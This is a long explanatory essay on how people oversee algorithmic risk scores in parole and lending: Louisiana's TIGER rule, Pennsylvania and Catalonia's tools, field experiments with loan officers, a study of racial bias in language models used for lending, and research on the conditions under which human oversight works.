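In 2021 Alonzo Allen was serving a 40-year sentence for drug offences and for carrying a gun. The risk instrument TIGER rated him a moderate risk. The state had revoked his parole twice, and prison staff had written him up for contraband that included a pencil sharpener and $2 worth of sugar. At his hearing, the warden praised his work on his addictions and said he had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. A board member, Alvin Roche' Jr., asked whether TIGER might be wrong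 and whether Allen could prove it. Allen said it was wrong. The board voted unanimously to release him. Nearly four years later he was sober, was working full time as a truck driver and had not violated his parole.

Calvin Alexander had the same score and a similar criminal history. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and had served more than half of a 20-year sentence on drug charges. He had learned a trade, taken anger management classes and enrolled in drug treatment, and his disciplinary record was clean. His hearing was due in September 2024, but two months earlier prison officials wrote that he was no longer eligible. Earlier parole violations count heavily in TIGER, and decades earlier Alexander had broken the terms of his parole by drinking and staying out after curfew.

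Allen's success does not show that his score was wrong. If 40 of every 100 moderate-risk prisoners reoffend, 60 do not, and Allen may be one of the 60. The hearing gave the board evidence about which group he belonged to. One case cannot establish how well boards use such evidence, and journalists have a reason to choose a case that turned out well. The board might have refused Alexander, but he lost his chance of release before any member could ask him Roche's question.

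When ProPublica reported on the law in April 2025, about 13,000 people, nearly half of Louisiana's prisoners, had moderate or high risk ratings, though some were ineligible for parole anyway. Seven national experts said no other state used risk scores to exclude prisoners from parole automatically.

### How much of the fall the score explains

Paroles have fallen steeply since Governor Jeff Landry, who campaigned against early release, took office in January 2024. The figures for the earlier period come from ProPublica, and those for the later period come from the Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report*. ProPublica counts 714 hearings in the later period instead of 734, but the same number of releases.

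| | 2022–2023 | 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 1,785 | 734 |
| Prisoners paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Share of hearings that ended in parole | 48% | 25% |

The algorithm may not explain all of this, because Louisiana made several other changes to parole at about the same time. Landry appointed five of the board's seven members. The 2024 legislation required a unanimous vote in every case, where a majority had often been enough. Prisoners now need three years without a disciplinary offence instead of one, and those refused parole must wait five years to reapply instead of two. The state also abolished parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after 1 August 2024, although few of them would have been eligible yet.

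If the board had kept approving 48% of cases, its 734 hearings would have freed about 353 people instead of 185. The score cannot explain that difference of roughly 170, because it reduces releases by preventing hearings. Limiting hearings to low-risk prisoners should, if anything, have raised the approval rate.

The new members and the unanimity rule are more likely causes. Steve Prator and Carolyn Stapleton, both Landry appointees, voted for parole in only about 21% of their cases. The chair, an appointee of the previous governor, did so nearly twice as often. Under a unanimity rule, one sceptical member can lower the rate considerably, because a panel can approve no more cases than its strictest member does.

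Even under the old rules, a single member could block release in some cases. In August 2025 four of five members voted to release Ray Soileau, who was serving 14 years for punching his mother and then fighting the police. His mother, who has one leg, asked the board to send him home to help her, and the assistant chief of the police department that arrested him also supported release. Stapleton voted no because he considered Soileau a danger to his family. Soileau would have needed a unanimous vote under the old rules too, because his offence involved an attack on an officer, but the new law made him wait longer for another hearing.

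The board confirmed that between 1 August and 13 December 2024 it cancelled at least 70 hearings because of prisoners' ratings. At that pace, cancellations would account for about a quarter of the drop in hearings over the two years. The score's real share could be considerably higher, because this count leaves out any hearings that officials never scheduled because of a rating. The stricter conduct rule must have prevented other hearings.

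The board attributes part of the fall to a change in who is in prison. Reforms in 2017 released many nonviolent offenders, and according to the board's annual report, more than 55% of prisoners in 2025 had been convicted of violent offences, up from about 43% in 2012. People with low risk scores may also have committed very serious crimes. TIGER's developers examined 15 years of releases and found that none of the people convicted of second-degree murder had returned to prison. A board that concentrates on the original offence will therefore refuse many of the people with the lowest scores.

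### Efficiency, safety and retroactive punishment

Patrick McMath, the state senator who wrote the bill, argued that hopeless applications were crowding out deserving ones. Screening by score would let the board concentrate on people with a real chance. That would be reasonable if the board had been overwhelmed, but by 2023 it was already hearing 40% fewer cases than in 2016.

The other argument was safety. Landry blamed early release for a "revolving door" of criminals. The corrections department's figures do not support singling out parole, since 22.2% of parolees returned within five years, compared with 40.3% of people released at the end of their sentences. But the lower rate does not show that parole prevents crime, because the board chose people it expected to do well.

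Research on judges could support a better defence of the law. In one large city, about nine in ten bail judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. If parole boards are no better, removing their discretion could prevent mistakes. But Louisiana removed only the board's power to be more lenient than the score. The board may still refuse parole to any low-risk prisoner who comes before it, so the law allows harsh overrides and bans lenient ones, regardless of how well chosen they are.

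Many prisoners whose scores exclude them from parole still leave prison early, because the law makes release through good-behaviour credits mandatory. In 2025 the board began reviewing information on these prisoners' risks and needs so that it can set suitable conditions of supervision. This is close to what TIGER's developers originally wanted.

The change will probably be expensive. *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) cites a forecast by the Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, that the parole rollback will double the prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion of new prisons. The population had grown by only about 1,700 in Landry's first two years. The forecast also includes the effect of abolishing parole for new offences, so it does not show what the score alone will cost.

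The constitutional objection is that the law punishes people more severely for crimes they committed before it existed. Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence. Taking it away because of a score that a prisoner cannot lower therefore seems to increase the punishment retroactively. Under the test the US Supreme Court applied in cases in 1995 and 2000, a change in parole rules is unconstitutional if it creates a sufficient risk of longer imprisonment. In both cases the Court accepted longer gaps between hearings, partly because the boards could still hold an earlier hearing if a prisoner's circumstances changed. Louisiana's board cannot do that for Alexander, so his claim is stronger than those prisoners' claims were. The state could answer that he never had a right to parole, only to be considered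 for it.

No court seems to have settled the question. WBRZ's *Lawsuit accuses Louisiana prison system of delaying inmates' release* (2026) describes a lawsuit about people the state held past their release dates, not about the score. The board's legislative goals for 2026 covered medical parole, alternatives to revocation and juvenile eligibility, but included no change to the score rule.

### Forecasts that left the board in charge

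Pennsylvania's parole board instead gave its members forecasts from a machine-learning model and let them decide. The model sorted prisoners by whether they were likely to have no new arrest, an arrest for a nonviolent crime or an arrest for a violent one. Richard Berk, the criminologist who developed it, evaluated the results in *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions and Recidivism* (2017).

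The board received forecasts for some cases but not others, and Berk considered the split close to random. He compared the two groups and found no effect on the overall release rate. The forecasts did seem to change which prisoners the board released. The board also seemed to distinguish between prisoners forecast to commit violent crimes and those forecast to commit lesser ones, a distinction that a single "high risk" label would have hidden.

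Berk estimated the effect on crime using a form of regression discontinuity, a method that relies on a known rule for assigning people to different treatments. He concluded that, on balance, the forecasts reduced both violent and nonviolent rearrests.

That is a better result than Virginia got from its sentencing tool, plausibly because parole boards care a great deal about future violence, whereas sentencing judges may have reasons to be lenient with a risky 19-year-old. But the evidence on rearrests is weaker than the evidence on release decisions, since it depends on more statistical assumptions, and Berk was assessing his own model. The study compared a board with forecasts to a board without them, so it does not show whether members improved on the forecasts when they departed from them, or whether the board would have done better by following the model every time.

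### The wrong answer on Glenn Rodríguez's form

Discretion helps a prisoner only if the board can recognise a bad score. New York's board was free to disregard Rodríguez's COMPAS score when it refused him parole in 2016. An evaluator had contributed to that score by wrongly answering yes to a question about notable disciplinary issues, although Rodríguez had what the law professor Rebecca Wexler called a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation.

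Corrections staff, not the board, complete the questionnaire, and neither board members nor Rodríguez could see the secret formula. The board could have ignored the score or guessed how far to discount it, but a cautious official has little reason to do either for a man rated dangerous.

Rodríguez won parole at a later hearing in 2017, with the answer still uncorrected. His board had the discretion to release him despite the mistake, but by then he had spent many extra months in prison. Under Louisiana's rule, a false entry that moved a prisoner from low to moderate risk would keep him from any hearing until the corrections department agreed to change the entry.

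### Catalonia's 3.2%

Prisons in Catalonia, Spain, have used a tool called RisCanvi since 2009. Its full version has 43 factors, and staff repeat the assessment about every six months. Unlike TIGER, it includes behaviour in prison and response to treatment, so a prisoner can improve his rating. The prison's treatment team can change the result before passing the file on, and a judge who supervises prisons decides whether to grant conditional release.

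In 2021 the journalists Gemma Saura and Laura Aragó reported in the newspaper *La Vanguardia* that staff departed from the algorithm's result in only 3.2% of cases. This may be rubber-stamping, but many of the 43 answers depend on the staff's own judgement. A psychologist who thinks a prisoner has changed can record this in the answers, and will then have less reason to override the total. The low rate is compatible with careful assessment when staff fill in the answers and with no review of the result afterwards. It also doesn't include judges' decisions, which may go against the rating.

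Manuel Portela, Carlos Castillo and colleagues ran an experiment in which people used a machine-learning version of RisCanvi to predict whether released prisoners would return to prison within two years. Participants included online workers, students and professionals who used the real tool. Algorithmic support made predictions more accurate in every group, though the gains were not always statistically significant. The professionals did not want a fully automated system, but they saw some value in using the tool to check their own predictions in difficult cases. The experiment tested forecasting, so it does not show whether officials were right in the 3.2% of real cases where they overrode the tool.

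### Early release in England and Wales

The UK government's early release scheme, which began on 1 October 2026, uses no risk score or parole hearing. The Institute for Government's *How will the new prison early release scheme work?* explains that most adults with standard fixed-length sentences now leave automatically after a third of the term, instead of 40% or 50%. A second group leaves after half instead of two-thirds. Ministers excluded offences such as rape and manslaughter. A computer does not choose who is released, although the headline of The National's *UK government early prisoner release scheme boosted by AI* (2026) might suggest that it does.

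The UK government's *Prisons and probation* describes new AI tools that link records about the same prisoner and extract key details from emailed court warrants so that the warrants reach the right prison. A separate digital service, which the government does not describe as AI, calculates release dates. Staff remain responsible for the result. In Rhodes and Docherty (2022), *Calculate Release Dates*, a manager at Holme House prison describes giving the final sign-off on calculations before release. The House of Commons Library's *Prisoners released in error* reports that, since October 2025, governors have also had to confirm that staff have followed every step on a checklist.

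These tools address mistakes that a second person with the file could find, such as a misdirected warrant or a misread sentence, rather than wrong forecasts. Prisons in England and Wales released 179 people in error in the year to March 2026, the justice secretary told a parliamentary committee (Lammy 2026, *Government response to independent review into releases in error*). This was 32% fewer than the year before. The government credits both stronger checks and AI, but it deployed the warrant and record-linking tools in April 2026, after that period ended. Extra human checks probably explain more of the fall. The UK government has promised £8 million for more manual checks in the courts, including 165 extra staff (*Digital overhaul of prison system to drive down release errors*).

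The scheme shows that a state can release people without assessing whether they have changed. Ministers originally called it "earned progression", but prisoners do not have to prove good behaviour. Serious misconduct can, however, add days to their time in prison. The Institute for Government thinks it would be unfair to make prisoners earn their release while so few can get work or education. The same objection applies to parole hearings, since a board that rewards courses will favour prisoners who had access to them.

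The Parole Board still decides when many people serving life or extended sentences can leave prison, and its files normally include a reoffending assessment. A British prisoner can therefore face the same problem as Rodríguez. *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*, from the civil liberties group Statewatch, counts 9,420 such assessments across prisons and probation in a single week, and reports complaints from prisoners who could not get false entries corrected.

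### What a hearing adds

The best evidence for parole hearings comes from how prisoners behave before them. The economist Ilyana Kuziemko studied a change in Georgia that ended parole for certain offenders. They broke more prison rules, completed fewer rehabilitation programmes and reoffended more often after release than prisoners who could still earn parole. Alexander and the others whom Louisiana excludes from hearings have lost much the same incentive. Taking courses will not change their risk scores, though they can still earn good-time credits.

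Kuziemko also found that Georgia's board had generally kept higher-risk prisoners in for longer, as a board should if its purpose is to prevent crime. Testimony may have helped the board judge who was higher-risk. A warden who has watched a prisoner for years knows things that are not on a form, and a relative can tell the board whether the prisoner has somewhere to live.

The people at a hearing also bring in things that nobody would deliberately put into a score. In July 2025 Tyrone Charles asked a Louisiana panel to release him after three decades in prison for an armed robbery he committed at 20. A man who helps former prisoners promised him housing and a job. Prator, who cast the only vote against him, had been Shreveport's police chief when the force investigated the robbery. Whatever his reasons, a prisoner could reasonably doubt that Prator had judged the case afresh.

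The outcome can also depend on who is in office. Terrance Winn, who spoke for Charles, told ProPublica that 17 of the 18 prisoners he supported in the three years before Landry's inauguration got parole, but only 2 of 12 did afterwards. The cases may have differed, but probably not enough to explain the drop.

In a famous 2011 study of inconsistency, Shai Danziger and colleagues found that Israeli judges on parole panels granted about 65% of requests at the start of a session and almost none just before a food break. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without lawyers, who usually lose, tended to be heard at the end of a session. Hunger is therefore a doubtful explanation for the pattern, and the real one may be that these prisoners lacked lawyers.

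The strongest evidence that parole boards use their discretion poorly comes from New York. For *An Algorithmic Assessment of Parole Decisions*, Hannah Laqueur and Ryan Copus trained a model on people whom the state's board had released between 2012 and 2015. They estimated that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without raising the arrest rate, by choosing the lowest-risk prisoners. Such estimates are somewhat easier to check for parole than for bail, because most prisoners who are refused parole are eventually released. Laqueur and Copus tested the model on some of these prisoners, and it still predicted well enough to support their conclusion. However, these people were older than they would have been if the board had released them. A board may also lawfully refuse a low-risk prisoner because the crime was serious.

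If boards err mainly by keeping low-risk people in prison, forbidding them to release higher-risk people does not correct that error. New York adopted a more promising rule in 2017. When its board refuses parole despite a favourable risk assessment, it must now identify the part of the assessment it is departing from and give a reason specific to that prisoner. The rule would not have helped Rodríguez, because his score overstated his risk and the board agreed with it when it refused him parole.

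## Loan officers and credit models

A lender learns more about its mistakes than a parole board does. Within a few years it knows which borrowers repaid, and it loses money on those who did not. It can also run experiments that a parole board could hardly justify, such as letting a model decide half of all applications. Lending offers some of the best evidence on whether people improve on a model, although much of that evidence is about financial results.

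### Where people still act

Some lenders process a large share of applications automatically, while others still rely mainly on people, as Khoei notes. Even where software makes most of the decisions, managers set the policy, including the lowest acceptable score and the price of risk, and a mistake there affects every applicant. Loan officers decide the cases that the software refers to them, perhaps because the score falls in a middle range or the applicant has hardly any credit history. Other staff check pay slips, call employers and handle individual complaints, such as a wrong address on file, where a mistake affects only one applicant.

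Laws on automated decisions mostly concern the person who approves or refuses a single application. Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025), in *Crediting Humans*, think this focus is too narrow. They studied German consumer lending through documents, roundtables and interviews with experts, and mapped the people and systems involved in a decision. They count as a "human in the loop" anyone who significantly affects the quality of decisions at any stage of a system's life. This would include the analyst who chose the model's training data, but might exclude an employee who approves whatever the computer proposes.

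The study builds on a list of nine roles by the law professor Rebecca Crootof and her co-authors, including correcting the system's recommendations, helping people use it and taking responsibility for the result. Züger and colleagues add the handling of special cases and argue for a broader view of the "resilience" role, in which people step in when the system fails. For example, a model trained on data from ordinary years might produce wrong scores for thousands of applicants whose employers have closed temporarily during a pandemic. Züger and colleagues also object to holding employees liable for decisions they lack the means to influence. Since the SCHUFA judgment, a German lender may still be subject to the rules on automated decisions even if it puts such an employee at the end of the process.

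According to the study, a good credit decision for a lender is at least profitable, lawful and unlikely to end in default. Another standard is whether it discriminates. These standards can conflict. A lender that overcharges a reliable borrower, for example, makes a profit and suffers no default but treats the borrower unfairly.

### Replacing the underwriter

The largest experiment compared human underwriters with an automated system that did their whole job. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied a large American car lender that introduced automated underwriting in 2013, kept its human underwriters, and randomly assigned each application to a human or the automated system.

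Most of these borrowers were risky. Interest rates averaged about 19%, and nearly a quarter of the loans ended in default. Borrowers applied through a car dealer, who sent each application to several lenders and chose among their bids. After the lender won a loan, its staff spent several days verifying the borrower's details and renegotiated the price if something did not check out.

| | Human underwriters | Machine |
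|---|---|---|
| Profit as a share of the money invested | 26.4% | 29.1% |
| Default rate | 23.5% | 21.9% |
| Average interest rate | – | 0.44 percentage points higher |

Profit was therefore about 10% higher with the machine, and defaults were about 7% lower. Many of the loans were still running, so the researchers had to estimate part of the profit, but they found a similar gap among older loans that needed no estimates.

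Some of the extra profit came from charging borrowers higher rates. Raising the rate on a five-year, $15,000 loan from 19% to 19.44% adds about $3.60 to each monthly payment. But higher rates alone don't explain why fewer borrowers defaulted, so the machine was probably also better at matching rates to risk.

The underwriters may have known the risks and underpriced the loans anyway. Jansen and colleagues explain that they earned a monthly commission, and that a lower interest rate made them more likely to win the auction. The lender tried to control this with rules. If a high-risk customer wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value, the underwriter needed an exception and had to charge more. On a $12,000 car, the limit was $15,000, so a loan of $14,990 avoided the restriction.

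Human-underwritten loans clustered just below the limit. In slides from 2021, Jansen and colleagues report that the machine's loans in that range had a default rate 8 percentage points lower after three years, and that its profit advantage grew to 7.5 points. A person who earns a commission for closing a deal can treat a safety limit as a target, an incentive the machine did not have.

The gap was also larger for complex loans, meaning those on which default was hard to predict. People and the machine performed about equally well on simple, low-risk loans. This is a problem for lenders that automate the easy cases and give the difficult ones to people. A 2022 study by Liu similarly found that a machine-learning model outperformed loan officers at a Chinese small-business lender. The officers used fewer of the available facts and gave too much weight to the most conspicuous ones.

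The lender randomly assigned about 2 million applications, which produced roughly 140,000 loans, although an earlier abstract by Jansen and colleagues refers to 140,000 randomly assigned applications. The difference matters because the researchers could not see the rejected applications. People and the machine funded similar numbers of loans, but they may have chosen different applicants. Nobody can tell from these data how many reliable borrowers either turned away, or whether either treated Black and white applicants differently.

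The experiment also does not show whether underwriters could have improved on the machine if they had seen its recommendations first. Several other studies have tested that arrangement.

### Facts that the model lacks

Many companies let business customers pay for goods weeks after delivery. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a platform that advises such suppliers on how much credit to extend. Its model predicts whether a customer will pay late and turns the prediction into a score and a recommended credit limit.

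The researchers added a slider that let suppliers move the score and the limit up or down, with instructions to use their "expertise and private information". The 428 suppliers had almost 500,000 customers between them. Half of the suppliers, chosen at random, got the slider, while the rest continued to see only the model's recommendations. Both groups could depart from the model to some extent, so the experiment compared more discretion with less. After the change, deviations from the recommended limits grew 18% more among suppliers with the slider. These suppliers moved credit from some customers to others without lending more in total.

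Suppliers with the slider ended up with customers who paid more reliably and had better credit scores, but the reduction in credit risk came entirely from private firms with no public financial statements and no social media accounts. The slider made no detectable difference for public companies or for private firms with social media accounts, apparently because the model already had enough information about them. A supplier that had dealt with an obscure family business for years knew things about it that weren't in any database.

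Discretion increased credit risk when several suppliers competed for the same customer. But the suppliers with the slider won more orders from these customers, so they may have accepted the risk on purpose. Costello and colleagues caution that their experiment was short and that trade credit differs from other lending. Costello sits on the platform's advisory board.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, looked more closely at what loan officers learn and how they use it. They studied a small-business lender in Zhejiang, China, where loan officers made the decisions until 2020 and a model made all of them without human review from 2021. In mid-2023 the company brought loan officers back. Regulators had capped its interest rate at 24%, so it could no longer cover high risks by charging more, and growing competition had pushed it towards customers whose finances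 were harder to judge from data.

The model now analyses more than 20,000 variables and recommends whether to approve a loan, for how much, at what rate and for how long. The company then randomly assigns the application to an officer, who meets online for about half an hour with the applicant and the employee who prepared it. The officer makes the final decision and must write down the reasons.

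For loans approved in 2024, Chen and colleagues compared the profit on the officer's terms with an estimate of the profit on the model's terms. Suppose the model recommends lending 200,000 yuan for a year at 20%, and the officer lends 300,000 at the same rate. The larger loan earns the company another 20,000 yuan in interest, or 6.7% of the amount lent, if the borrower repays in full, but loses it another 100,000 if the borrower repays nothing.

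On average, the officers added to profits, mainly by changing loan sizes. Their contributions varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 6% of the amount borrowed. The table converts the study's main associations into yuan for a loan of 300,000 yuan.

| What Chen and colleagues measured | Associated change in the officer's contribution |
|---|---|
| Use of soft information, such as family support or the explanation for a lawsuit | 600 to 1,400 yuan more |
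| Weak or conflicting incentives, such as a borrower from the officer's hometown or an officer behind on approvals | 1,700 to 2,900 yuan less |
| Signs of distrust of the model, or of fatigue at peak hours and around holidays | 700 to 4,300 yuan less |

Talking with borrowers seems to add some value, but the same officer can easily lose as much by doing a favour or working when tired. These findings are correlations, and the study covers only approved loans, so it leaves out the profit the company missed when an officer refused a good customer. The measure also favours generous officers when most borrowers repay, because an officer who increased every loan without learning anything about the borrowers would appear to add value.

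In July 2024 the company began to consider the default rate of an officer's recent loans in performance reviews. After that, soft information added more value and conflicting incentives did less damage, but the harm associated with distrust of the model and with fatigue increased. Chen and colleagues suspect that the policy made both problems worse. Officers held responsible for defaults may have become more reluctant to rely on a recommendation they did not trust, but this is speculation.

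### Disagreeing at the right time

A loan evaluator with no private information can still improve on a model by noticing when its reasoning makes no sense. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) tested this in *The Power of Disagreement*, a field experiment on loan applications. Its four conditions differed in how much information evaluators had about each applicant and whether they could see the algorithm's reasons.

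Evaluators working with the algorithm made better decisions than evaluators or the algorithm alone, although the size of the benefit differed among the four conditions. Evaluators who judged applications differently from the algorithm disagreed with it more often, but this did not improve the results. They did better when they disagreed because a recommendation seemed to conflict with the reasons given for it, for example if the algorithm recommended refusing a man but listed his low debts and steady income as the main factors.

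In ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that showing evaluators the reasons made their disagreements more selective and more likely to correct a mistake, but not much more frequent.

This result is more encouraging than those of most laboratory experiments on explanations. The loan evaluators may have had more relevant knowledge than the online volunteers, and a contradiction is easy to check, like the route through the maze. They would probably still accept a bad recommendation if the model gave plausible reasons for it.

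Lu says that working with the algorithm reduced wrongful refusals without significantly increasing the number of approved loans that ended in default. He describes this as a gain in fairness because refusing a qualified applicant does harm. But one group could still face far more wrongful refusals than another, even if there are fewer overall.

### Which cases should reach a person

The results look contradictory until one compares what people were doing in each study.

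| Study | What it compared | Profit or sales | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | A machine with human underwriters | Profit 10.2% higher with the machine | Defaults 6.8% lower with the machine |
| Costello and colleagues | More discretion over a model's advice with less | More orders from customers that several suppliers wanted | Better with discretion, but only for the most obscure firms |
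| Wang and colleagues | Evaluators and an algorithm together with either alone | – | Fewer wrongful refusals, with no significant rise in bad approvals |
| Chen and colleagues | Officers' terms with the model's terms | Profit higher on average with officers | Counted as part of profit |

The car underwriters used their own judgment in place of the model's output, while the Chinese officers started from a recommendation and added what they had learned in a meeting. A person may be worse than a model at combining many facts but still know something important that the model lacks.

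"Difficult case" can also mean two things. Jansen and colleagues found that the machine's advantage was largest when default was hard to predict from the information on file. Similarly, officers in the Chen study added less value when the borrower already had loans elsewhere. Costello and colleagues found that people helped when there was little information to begin with. A bank that refers every application with a middling score to a loan officer treats both kinds of case alike. It would probably do better to check first whether the officer can find out anything new.

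Incentives affect how the officer uses that information. The car underwriters had a much stronger incentive to win auctions than to avoid a default two years later. An officer who wants to please a hometown friend may have excellent private information about him and still use it badly.

None of the main results compares men with women or one ethnic group with another. Even a clear rise in profit would not show whether such groups were treated fairly. The audit of an American online platform, for example, found that loans to women earned more partly because the platform overestimated their risk. Chen and colleagues count leniency towards people from an officer's hometown as a cost to the company, but it is also unfair to equally good applicants from elsewhere.

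### A fair recommender and a discriminatory one

The European Commission's research service tested whether professionals would stop a computer from discriminating. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 banking and human resources workers in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first needed applicants whose behaviour they could measure. They asked 528 members of the public in the two countries to do sums for five minutes, as a proxy for job performance. The same people also played a trust game in which each would receive a loan of 100 points that grew to 300, and had to decide how much to pay back. On average they returned 108 points.

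The researchers used these results to build two recommenders for hiring and two for lending. In each pair, one recommender used the applicant's gender and nationality along with age, education, income and a score for motivation and confidence. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" recommender left out gender and nationality.

The professionals then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. One group had no recommendations, another had the fair recommender, and a third had the discriminatory one. The researchers told participants which type they had, warned users of the discriminatory one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate, and showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. They also paid the professionals according to how well a chosen applicant had performed.

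Even when the recommender strongly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommender than the discriminatory one.

The Commission has summarised this result in two ways that seem hard to reconcile, but the full report supports both statements. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reported that they were just as likely to follow advice from either kind of system, which might suggest that they followed both closely. But with two applicants to choose from, a person who ignored the advice completely would still agree with it about half the time, so 55% agreement shows very little reliance, and reliance was equally low for both recommenders.

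The recommendations did not improve the professionals' results either. Bankers received an average of 109 points back when they chose alone, 107 with the fair recommender and 110 with the discriminatory one. Always following the advice would have earned them 115 and 120 points, respectively. These two figures may overstate the benefit of following the advice, because the researchers built the recommenders from the same 528 people the recommenders then rated, and did not test them on anyone else.

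The recommenders had only a weak influence, but they still changed who got chosen. Without a recommender, participants as a whole favoured women and Germans, although the bankers among them showed no bias by gender or nationality. The fair recommender reduced the preference for women. The discriminatory one moved choices towards men. According to the report's summary, this created a bias against women, but according to its detailed analysis, it only reduced the bias against men. Among male participants, the change was large enough to reverse the bias.

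The discriminatory recommender also made participants less likely to choose Italians. The change was greatest among Italian participants, who had shown no such bias on their own. German participants were already biased against Italians, and the fair recommender did not change that. Removing nationality from a model does not stop the person who reads the output from considering it, particularly if the applicant's nationality is still on the screen.

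The researchers also tested whether better information could help a prejudiced person discriminate more precisely, a danger they took from work by the economist T. A. Khan. For example, a lender might choose a woman over a man only if she is at least two points better. If she is really a 7 and he is a 6, an accurate, unbiased score shows the lender a gap of one point, and he picks the man. Without the score, he might misjudge them as an 8 and a 5 and pick her. The experiment found no sign of this effect, as participants' stated preferences affected their choices about equally with and without a recommender.

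Participants had little insight into the recommender or their own use of it. Those given the discriminatory recommender rated it no less fair than the others rated theirs, even though the researchers had told them how it worked. People who said they had relied on the recommendations were no more likely than others to have followed them. A bank that surveyed its loan officers about their oversight would learn little from answers like these.

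In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals said they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own ideas of fairness. This suggests that telling individual officers to watch for discrimination will achieve little if the bank's policy encourages it.

Playing a trust game for a few euros is quite different from deciding on a mortgage, and many real loan officers never have to choose between two applicants. They may also know their own lending system far better than participants knew this one. The experiment is best read as a reason not to assume that professionals will notice and resist discrimination just because someone has told them about it.

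### Language models as loan officers

Banks could also ask a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to assess an application. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) tested five models that were current in July 2024 and that anyone can download and run: Mistral v0.3 (7 billion parameters), two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion), Command-R and Command-R Plus.

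In their simplest test, the researchers described a Black or white man who walks into a bank for a loan, gave his credit score, and asked the models whether to approve the loan or what interest rate to charge. They changed only the man's race and removed randomness from the answers, so any difference had to come from race.

Mistral generally offered higher interest rates to Black men with credit scores below 600, and the gap shrank for scores above 650. Yet at the low scores the model was also more confident about approving Black applicants, so a bank that checked only approvals would have missed the problem, or even concluded that the model favored Black applicants. Across the models and the wider set of tests, minority applicants were on average less likely to be approved or received worse terms. The gaps were larger than those in historical American lending data, where minority borrowers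 pay about 0.07 to 0.08 percentage points more than comparable white borrowers.

Cook and Kazinnik reduced the racial gaps by a third on average, and by up to 70%, by adjusting the models' internal calculations to counteract the influence of race. This did not make the models worse at the task overall. Other researchers have tried to reduce bias by changing the instructions, but Cook and Kazinnik doubt that telling a model to ignore race is enough, because they found that the bias was deeply embedded in the models and worry that instructions might only hide it.

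Cook and Kazinnik acknowledge that lenders do not normally let a language model decide alone, and they present their test as a worst case. The test covers five models, none newer than July 2024. Developers have since released much stronger models, and the results do not establish whether these treat Black and white applicants alike. A lender would have to repeat the test on the model it plans to use. This is not difficult, because the lender can submit the same application twice with one word changed. A loan officer reviewing real applications has no second version to compare. If the model recommends a 9% rate for a Black applicant and would have recommended 8.5% for an otherwise identical white applicant, the officer sees only the 9%, which may look reasonable.

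## Conditions under which oversight works

A bank can check a model for bias in ways that no single loan officer can. Whether officers catch mistakes also depends a good deal on the support the bank gives them, much of which has to come before they start reviewing files.

In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, takes four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the relevant information, the freedom to override, and the intention to do the job properly. They also need skill, time and a way to find out whether they were right.

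### Facts that the tool lacks

A judge who has only the facts the tool already used can do little more than weigh them differently, and in experiments people usually did this worse than the tool. Reviewers who had information the tool lacked, such as the suppliers who dealt with obscure firms and the better-performing bail judges, have done better.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) sets out a statistical test for this kind of knowledge. In a simple version, a bank's loan officers rate each borrower, and the bank later looks for pairs with practically identical records where the officer rated one borrower as safer and exactly one of the two defaulted. An officer who knew nothing beyond the record would rate the borrower who repaid as safer about half the time. If the officers did so in 35 of 50 such pairs, they probably knew something else, because guessing would do that well only about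 once in 300 tries.

The researchers applied their test to emergency doctors deciding whether to admit patients with acute bleeding in the stomach or gut. The doctors' decisions seemed to reflect information missing from a common risk score, although the score was arguably more accurate overall. So reviewers who pass the test have something to add, but they can still do worse than the tool when they decide alone. The test also needs known outcomes, so a bank can run it only on loans it made, and a court only on people it released.

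### Skill and time

Since 2010, courts in the Basque Country have used a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor, judges and police officers there often lacked the training to interpret its scores and sometimes followed them uncritically.

Experience alone does not prevent automation bias. The EDPS also describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, their accuracy fell sharply, and experienced radiologists were susceptible too. Showing people the system's failures during training reduces automation bias, but Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that any training can remove it. Agencies usually adopt a tool because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the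 same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

Airport security software tests screeners by inserting fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and telling screeners at once whether they spotted them. A bank could test its loan officers the same way by planting mistakes in loan files. It could also give some officers five minutes per file and others fifteen, and see how many more mistakes the second group catches. If fifteen minutes makes a large difference and officers have time for only five, the bank has too few officers. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025), a report on AI in public benefits, advises agencies to add staff as the number of automated decisions grows, and to be extremely cautious about adopting a system they cannot staff in the long run.

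### Authority and incentives

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. It also reports that advisers had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to depart from the result.

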